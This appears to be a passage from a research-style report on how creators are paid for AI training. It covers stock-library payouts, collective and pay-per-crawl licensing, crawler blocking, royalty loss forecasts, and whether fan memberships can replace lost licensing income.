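The image library Shutterstock shares an average of 20% of its revenue from training licences among contributors through its Contributor Fund, in proportion to the material each supplied. Since January 2023, contributors have been able to opt out of future datasets, but Shutterstock had begun selling training data before then.

The best evidence on individual payments is photographer Robert Kneschke's 2023 survey of 58 colleagues. The median payment was 0.69 cents per image, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, the median portfolio of 2,112 images would have earned about $15. Shutterstock's fund pays twice a year, so a photographer would need more than 360,000 images to earn $5,000 a year.

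Kneschke estimated the total payment at $4.24 million by multiplying the median payment per image by the library's 615 million images. The average, 0.78 cents, is a better basis for a total and gives $4.8 million, though both estimates depend on his colleagues being typical. Shutterstock's deals with large technology companies initially ranged from $25 million to $50 million each, according to The Verge Today's *Shutterstock made AI-training deals with everyone, apparently*. Contributors' 20% share of a $25 million deal would be $5 million, or about 0.8 cents per image, which supports the rough size of these estimates.

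A typical photographer earns almost nothing even from a deal worth tens of millions of dollars, partly because Shutterstock keeps about 80% and partly because it splits the rest among so many images. If Shutterstock passed on all the money, a $15 payment would become $75. Current payments may be higher, since Kneschke's survey is more than three years old and most companies later expanded their deals.

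Adobe trains its Firefly image generator on pictures from its own stock library and pays contributors a yearly bonus. The fourth bonus, paid on September 17, 2026, depended on how many of a contributor's pictures Adobe had considered for training and how many licences those pictures had sold in the same twelve months. Adobe does not publish a rate, but it lowered recipients' minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for three months, which suggests that many bonuses were small. Contributors can't opt out of training, and Adobe decides each year whether to pay a bonus and how much.

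Chaimanowong warns that paying by volume may encourage people to upload AI images in bulk to claim a larger share. Adobe's formula reduces this risk by counting sales, but its bonus also covers AI-generated pictures, so some of the money meant to compensate people for AI training goes to people who use AI.

### Collective licences

A collective licence lets one organisation sell permission on behalf of thousands of rights owners. The buyer makes a single agreement and the organisation divides the fee among the owners, as music royalty societies have done for decades.

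Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026, for its AI search engine Scout. The collective had more than 3,000 media brands at launch (Seyfferth, 2026, *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*). Yahoo pays a fee tied to its revenue, but the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

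The collective bases each publisher's share on how much of its content Scout uses, how Scout uses it, and whether the answer credits the publisher. Deck (2026) explains in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that an article Scout consults only to check a fact may earn a smaller share. Digiday reports that Leeds has defended unequal shares by pointing out that Taylor Swift earns more per play than a garage band.

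Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing data, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. If an AI search service earned $100 million a year and paid 15%, the 3,000 brands would receive an average of $5,000 each before the collective deducted its share. Large news sites would probably get far more and small blogs far less. The estimate comes from an economic model, and since Yahoo's rate is secret, there is no public evidence that any AI company pays that much.

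Europe has older organisations that could do the same for individual creators. Stim, the Swedish songwriters' society, began offering AI companies a collective music licence in September 2025. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced the same year that it was working with authors' and publishers' societies on a licence for training AI on published writing. These organisations already collect and distribute royalties, so they can pay a songwriter or an author who has no fans. But they can pay creators this way only if AI companies buy the licences, and a company that believes it doesn't need permission to train has little reason to buy one.

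Under a statutory licence, creators could not refuse AI companies the use of their work unless they opted out, and a regulator might set a low rate. A study for the European Parliament recommends such a licence, with a regulator setting the royalties. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) favours one that publishers could leave to make their own deals. A committee of the British House of Lords instead wants the government to rule out new exceptions for AI training and strengthen voluntary licensing.

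### Charges for each crawl

AI companies collect material from the web with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy pages. The Internet Licensing Collective, then under a different name, introduced Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites state their terms in a form crawlers can read. The options include pay-per-crawl, a charge each time a crawler copies a page, and pay-per-inference, a charge each time an AI system uses the page in an answer, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*.

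A blogger with 500 posts who charged 1 cent per crawl would earn $300 a year if five AI companies copied every post once a month. To earn $5,000, she would need to charge about 17 cents per crawl, and at that price the companies might copy each post only once. A company that pays 1 cent to copy a post can also use it in 100,000 answers without paying her more. If she were instead paid a hundredth of a cent per answer, known as pay-per-inference, she would earn $10 from that post, but she would have to rely on the company to count its answers honestly.

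Payment for individual crawls is still new. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for nearly 20% of the internet, launched a pay-per-crawl marketplace in 2025. In July 2026 it announced a broader tool for charging people and bots for access, but customers could only join a waiting list, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

### Blocking crawlers to bargain

A creator can't charge for work that a crawler can take for free. Websites have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare's servers sit between a website and its visitors, so they can block a crawler before it reaches the page.

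In July 2026 Cloudflare began letting all its customers, including those on free plans, set separate rules for three kinds of AI traffic. Search crawlers index pages so that people can find them, agents visit pages on a user's behalf, and training crawlers collect material to build models. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* explains that a site can block each kind on all pages, only on pages with ads, or not at all. Since September 15, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers on new sites' pages with ads. A novelist who posts free stories on a page without ads has to turn on blocking herself.

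Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a crawler that both indexes pages for search and collects training data. Such mixed-purpose crawling made up 36.6% of crawler activity in Cloudflare's figures. When a site's rules for search and training differ, Cloudflare applies the stricter one to these crawlers. A blogger who blocks training therefore also blocks Googlebot and may disappear from Google's search results. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for search and training, so the blogger can block the training crawler and still get traffic from OpenAI's search.

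In July 2026, Patreon used Cloudflare's technology to block known AI training crawlers from all posts, while still admitting search crawlers. Chief executive Jack Conte wrote that creators deserve "credit, compensation, and consent", and that crawlers should stay away without these, according to 404 Media's *Patreon Blocks Crawlers From Stealing Creators' Work for AI Training*. Patreon did not announce any way for AI companies to buy access. The newsletter service Beehiiv instead lets its users choose which AI models to block.

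Patreon's creators probably lose little income from its block on AI crawlers. If Patreon sold access for $50 million a year, the most Meta pays News Corp, and passed on every cent, its 300,000 earning creators would receive an average of $167 each. The $50 million would equal about 2.5% of the $2 billion a year that fans already pay them. A promise not to sell members' work to AI companies may be worth more to Patreon than the fee if creators choose the platform because of it. But the block brings creators no new income, and crawlers could not normally read posts behind Patreon's paywall even without it.

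There is also a good deal that blocking can't stop:

- **Earlier copies:** A company that collected a story in 2022 still has it. Large companies already hold much of the web, so a block does more harm to new competitors.
- **Copies elsewhere:** Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, point out that a rule set by a website does not travel with a picture when someone reposts it on another site.
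- **Lost instructions:** An artist can put a refusal inside the image file itself, but many social media platforms strip out such information.
- **Disguise and piracy:** A filter for known crawlers can miss one that pretends to be an ordinary visitor, and no website's block would have kept Anthropic from downloading pirated books.

Blocking crawlers gives the most bargaining power to those who keep producing something an AI company needs, such as a news agency that can withhold tomorrow's election results. An AI company will hardly notice if one illustrator withholds her next drawing. She has more influence if thousands of others on the same platform also block crawlers, but the platform would then do the bargaining and might keep much of the fee.

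### How dependable licence income is

Creators can't count on licence income if the courts decide that AI companies don't need licences. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company may buy a used paperback for $5, scan it and train a model on it without paying the author. But his ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued. In the same week, another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful, because large numbers of AI-generated books could damage the market for human-written ones.

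AI companies may also pay for things the law does not require them to buy, such as fast and reliable access. In August 2026, media executives said that Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' work and had no plans to license it. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by November the company had signed a deal with the Associated Press for Election Night polling data. This is good evidence that an AI company will pay for fresh data even when it thinks training is lawful. It gives novelists and painters little reason to expect similar payments, because Anthropic was not reported to have bought even the agency's archive.

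Few AI companies want to negotiate with small creators. The Brookings analysis finds local newspapers, individual journalists and other creators "effectively absent" from the licensing market. It describes a top tier of private deals with well-known publishers and a lower tier of more than a dozen intermediaries that sell access or block crawlers. Even a deal offers limited protection. Publishers with AI licences at first got more clicks from chatbots than those without, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025 as clicks fell for both groups.

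Publishers usually respond by joining together. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* and other publishers have joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, negotiates template agreements that smaller publishers can sign, according to Digiday. These arrangements save small publishers the cost of negotiating, but they don't make AI companies need their work. Under a licence that pays by use, a site that Scout rarely consults will still earn very little. A writer gets a share only if she publishes her own work or her publisher passes the money on.

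Some authors also object that a single payment of about $3,100 per title is small compared with what they see as a continuing threat from AI competition, according to Veltman's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected similar objections when she approved the settlement. A settlement compensates for a past wrong, so it is not a good guide to what a continuing licence would pay.

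Royalties on a model's outputs would provide ongoing payments, but tracing each output to particular works is still impractical. Balan and colleagues explain that similarity-based methods can find training images that look like an output, but the resemblance doesn't prove that those images influenced it.

When HarperCollins' three-year licence expires, the publisher can ask for another fee. But a model trained on a book still retains the effects of that training, so unless the contract forbids further use of the model, the AI company has to pay again only if it wants to use the book to train a new model.

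## Whether fan payments have replaced licensing income

Most of creators' licensing income still comes from streaming services, broadcasters, bars and shops rather than AI companies. These customers could replace human work with AI-generated music, pictures and scripts, which would reduce that income. Whether fans could make up the difference depends on how much creators lose and which creators lose it.

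### How much licensing pays

Collecting societies gather royalties for creators and pass them on after deducting costs. Their international federation, CISAC, has 228 members representing more than five million creators. CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) puts the societies' total collections for 2024 at €13.97 billion, or about $15.1 billion.

| Type of work | Collected in 2024 |
|---|---|
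| Music | €12.59 billion |
| Film and television | €0.73 billion |
| Literature | €0.23 billion |
| Visual arts | €0.22 billion |
| Drama | €0.21 billion |

Songwriters share the music royalties with their publishers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. The literature total consists mostly of secondary royalties, such as photocopying fees, and excludes what publishers pay authors for each book sold. Stock-image libraries such as Shutterstock pay photographers directly, so their payments don't appear in the visual arts total either.

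*CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that worldwide royalty collections rose by 11.3% in 2025 to about €15.5 billion. About 52% of the increase came from one American society that CISAC had not counted before. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4%. Royalties from television and radio fell by around 3%, while those from concerts and background music rose by 7.7%.

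### How much AI may take

The most widely quoted forecast is that AI will put 24% of music creators' royalties at risk by 2028. It comes from PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which CISAC commissioned. The consultants worked it out as follows:

1. They divided the royalties that societies collect by source, such as streaming or radio.
2. They projected each source to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist.
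3. They estimated the share of each that AI music would take: about 30% of digital royalties and 22% of those from broadcasting and background music.
4. They multiplied and added up the losses, which came to €4 billion in 2028.

The forecast loss is relative to what creators would earn in 2028 without AI, not to what they earn today. If €4 billion is 24% of that total, the total would be nearly €17 billion, and creators would still collect around €13 billion, about as much as they did in 2024.

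The third step is the weakest. The shares come from interviews and workshops with industry experts and collecting societies, and the societies have a reason to expect large losses because they want AI companies to buy licences. PMP Strategy expected AI music to take about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, but it made up only about 0.5% of streams on Deezer that autumn. The share could be higher on services that recommend AI music, but this part of the forecast looks too high so far.

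Other versions of the forecast also need careful reading. CISAC says in its 2025 report that AI music will be worth €40 billion by 2028, but the original study gives that figure as a five-year total, with €16 billion for 2028 alone. Ancsy (2026), in *ProArt*, reports that a Hungarian industry group expects a smaller loss, 19% of the country's music royalties in 2028. That estimate is based partly on sixteen interviews within the industry.

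The expected losses are largest where the audience seldom knows who did the work. PMP Strategy predicts that music libraries, which supply ready-made background music to television producers and advertisers, will lose about 60% of their revenue to AI. In film and television, it estimates that 56% of the income of dubbing and subtitle translators is at risk, compared with 15% to 20% for screenwriters and directors. Few viewers know who translated the subtitles, so few would join a translator's membership page.

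### What creators live on

Royalties are a small part of most musicians' income. DiCola's *Money from Music* reports that songwriting and recordings together provided an average of 12% of music income in a 2011 survey of over 5,000 American musicians. Live performance provided 28%, teaching 22% and merchandise only 2%. The average musician could keep most of their income without royalties, but a songwriter who doesn't perform could lose nearly all of their income.

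The survey took place two years before Patreon opened, so it can't show how much memberships add to income. More recent figures suggest that most musicians earn little from music, whatever the source. Among the musicians in five countries whom de Rijk and Prey surveyed, 77% earned less than €10,000 a year from music. Those with lower incomes were the most likely to call streaming "extremely important" to their careers, although 83% of all respondents were dissatisfied with streaming royalties.

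Authors also combine several kinds of work. In the Authors Guild's survey of American writers, full-time authors earned a median of $10,000 from books in 2022, and $20,000 including other writing-related work, such as teaching and speaking.

Illustrators depend more on commissions and sales than on royalties. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) lists private commissions, editorial work, and prints sold online and at conventions as continuing sources of income. In an older, informal survey of artists by the art blog Muddy Colors, the organiser was surprised by how few reported income from Patreon and other subscriptions. The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International* reports that British comics creators often hold several jobs and that 13% rely on state benefits.

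British visual artists' earnings fell while fan platforms were growing. CREATe, a copyright research centre, found that artists for whom art was their main occupation had a median self-employed income of £12,500 in 2023, 47.5% less in real terms than in 2010. Image generators became common only in 2022, so AI can't have caused most of the fall. Fan payments didn't make up for the typical artist's loss, although some artists might have earned even less without them.

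None of these surveys reports how many people receive both royalties and fan payments. The overlap is probably largest among performers who write their own material. A singer who writes her own songs can collect royalties when a radio station plays them and also sell memberships to people who like her voice. Other creators may receive only one of the two, such as a podcaster with many members or a composer of background music who collects royalties.

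### Whether there is a loss to replace

Fan payments can have replaced licensing income only if creators have lost some of it, and the evidence on losses is mixed. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared American artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or assist with. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others through 2023, though in some versions of the analysis employment in them grew more slowly that year. The study measures total earnings, so a rise in income from other work could hide a drop in licence fees. AI systems have also improved greatly since 2023.

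More recently, America's creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Politano warns that it is extremely difficult to prove how many of those losses AI caused, partly because media companies prefer not to discuss their use of AI.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists. Of these, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, so many of those who reported fewer opportunities did not yet report a lower income. Both shares are probably higher than among artists in general, because the respondents volunteered for a survey about AI's effects on their work and 99% of them disliked generative AI.

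Those answers also suggest that losses and fan support come from different customers. Artists in formal jobs were more likely to have employers who encouraged AI. Artists who sell prints at conventions or take private commissions often said their customers rejected it, and one illustrator and printmaker wrote that AI art had "just brought me more customers". If this pattern holds generally, an artist who already sells to the public may gain from resistance to AI, while one who works for an advertising agency loses her job to AI.

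Organisations that collect fees for copying text and images also surveyed nearly 2,000 people in 2026. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that more than 90% agreed that AI had directly reduced rightsholders' earnings. Respondents did not say by how much, and the organisations would benefit from selling AI licences. More than half of respondents thought such licences would greatly improve their economic situation, but for most photographers that would require much higher rates than Shutterstock's contributors reported in 2023.

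### What happened after file sharing

The closest historical parallel is the fall in record sales after Napster opened in 1999 and let people swap songs online without paying. American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion that year to about $7 billion in 2014, according to the record industry. File sharing contributed to the drop, but so did shops starting to sell single songs that people once had to buy as part of an album.

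Musicians replaced some of their lost record income with money from concerts. The economist Alan Krueger (2005) found in *The Economics of Real Superstars* that American concert prices rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17%. He suggested that musicians had kept tickets cheap because concerts helped to sell records, and that they had more reason to charge what fans would pay once records earned less.

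Concert income went mainly to stars. Krueger found that the top 1% of performers took 56% of it in 2003, up from 26% in 1982, though most of those years came before file sharing. In *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* (2012), Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased small artists' concert revenue, perhaps because more people had heard their songs. It had almost no effect on stars' concert revenue. Songwriters who never performed gained nothing from higher ticket prices.

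Some famous bands, such as Radiohead, also did well by selling directly to fans, but the industry's recovery came mostly from streaming. Worldwide recorded-music revenue grew for the eleventh year running in 2025, to $31.7 billion (Beach, 2026, *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan*). In the United States, paid subscriptions brought in $3.4 billion of the roughly $6 billion the industry earned in the first half of 2026 (Connelly, 2026, *RIAA Reports $6 Billion In Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue*). Subscribers pay for access to music, and the streaming services pay for licences to provide it, so the industry replaced its lost revenue mainly with new licensing income rather than voluntary support.

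Musicians kept releasing new music while revenue was falling. In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, Joel Waldfogel (2012) measured the quality of each year's music. He counted how many of the year's albums appeared on critics' best-album lists, and he estimated how often people bought its songs and radio stations played them, adjusting for the music's age. Neither measure declined after Napster. In later work with Luis Aguiar, he reported that the number of new recordings tripled between 2000 and 2008.

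Judged only by new work, the fall in revenue did surprisingly little damage. Waldfogel attributed this to digital technology, which had made music much cheaper to record, distribute and promote. A band that could make an album on a laptop needed less revenue to justify making it. It is harder to know what music would have been made if costs had fallen but revenue had not.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. People who downloaded a pirated song still heard the band, learned its name and might buy a ticket, but people who hear an AI song learn nothing about the musicians whose recordings trained the model. Small artists therefore don't get the extra attention that seems to have helped them before. AI also lowers the cost of making music, as laptops did, but it does so even more for human musicians' competitors.

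Concerts are also a poor substitute for licensing income for creators who don't perform. An illustrator can sell prints at a convention, but a composer of background music for cookery programmes is unlikely to sell concert tickets. The record industry could eventually offer legal streaming in place of piracy because it owned the songs people wanted, whereas a television producer who is satisfied with an AI track doesn't need the composer's music.

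### Two creators who lose $5,000

Suppose that a podcaster and a composer of library music each lose $5,000 a year in licensing income. The podcaster had licensed old episodes to a radio network, and the composer had licensed background tracks to television producers. The example assumes that:

- the podcaster has 10,000 regular listeners, while only 300 people follow the composer by name;
- 2% of each audience will pay $5 a month, which is within the range of the newsletters described earlier;
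- each creator keeps $4.05 of every payment after fees, or $48.60 per member per year.

| | Podcaster | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to replace $5,000 | 103 | 103 |
| Share of the audience that would have to pay | 1% | 34% |
| Members if 2% pay | 200 | 6 |
| Yearly income from those members | $9,720 | $292 |

The podcaster more than makes up her loss, while the composer recovers about 6% of his. He would have to charge six members about $80 a month each to replace the full $5,000. He could instead build a following of more than 5,000 people, but television viewers who like his music have no easy way to find out who wrote it.

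Together, the two creators lost $10,000 and received $10,012 from fans. The fan payments replaced the lost income in total, but not for each creator.

The podcaster's result also depends on when her members joined. If she already had 200 members before she lost the licence, their payments don't replace any of the lost income, because she would have received them anyway. A creator's total fan income can therefore appear to replace licensing income even when none of it is new. To make up the loss, the podcaster would need another 103 members, bringing the paying share of her audience to 3%, or she could raise the price from $5 to about $7.40 if nobody left. She would also have to keep replacing members who left.

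For many illustrators, commissions may be a more realistic replacement for licensing income than memberships. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026) puts the median day rate for British illustrators at £350. At that rate, an illustrator who lost £3,500 a year in licence fees would need ten more days of paid work a year to replace them. That is easier than finding dozens of permanent supporters, but only if clients are still commissioning pictures.

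### Total, recipients and new work

Readers and fans pay roughly $2.5 billion a year through Patreon and Substack together, about a sixth of what collecting societies took in during 2024. Including other services would raise the total, and excluding purchases of extras and paywalled posts would lower it. For these payments to count as a replacement for licensing income, almost all of the money would have to be new, but fans were already paying much of it before AI threatened royalties.

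How much more fans would have to pay depends heavily on the forecast. To replace a loss of €4 billion (about $4.3 billion) in music royalties, payments on the two platforms would have to nearly triple, and every extra dollar would have to go to songwriters and publishers. If the loss were only a tenth as large, as Deezer's figures for 2025 might suggest, an increase of about 18% would be enough, which could be achievable.

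The money would still tend to reach different people. Podcasters receive nearly a third of what fans pay on Patreon, while music accounts for about 90% of the royalties that collecting societies gather. Those societies represent around seventeen times as many creators as earn money on Patreon, although many of their members probably receive little or nothing in a given year. Translators and composers of background music would have to become public figures to collect from fans, and many do that work because they prefer to stay out of public view.

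The effect on new work is less clear. Most musicians earn so little from royalties that losing them might not change how much they record, and the years after Napster give some support to this. A library composer who depends on royalties is more likely to stop. Fan income also takes time to earn. De Rijk and Prey found that 23% of musicians already spent more than half of their working time on tasks such as social media, tour planning and communicating with fans. A musician who replaces a licence fee with memberships may earn the same but have less time to write songs.

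None of these studies follows the same creators' licensing income and fan payments before and after they lost licences to AI. Such a study could match collecting societies' records with payments on Patreon, then compare composers in fields where AI has taken much of the work with those in fields where it has taken little. Any extra rise in the first group's fan income would show how much of the loss fans had replaced. El Sanyoura and Anderson's records of every Patreon pledge show that the fan side of such a study is possible, but the records end in 2020.
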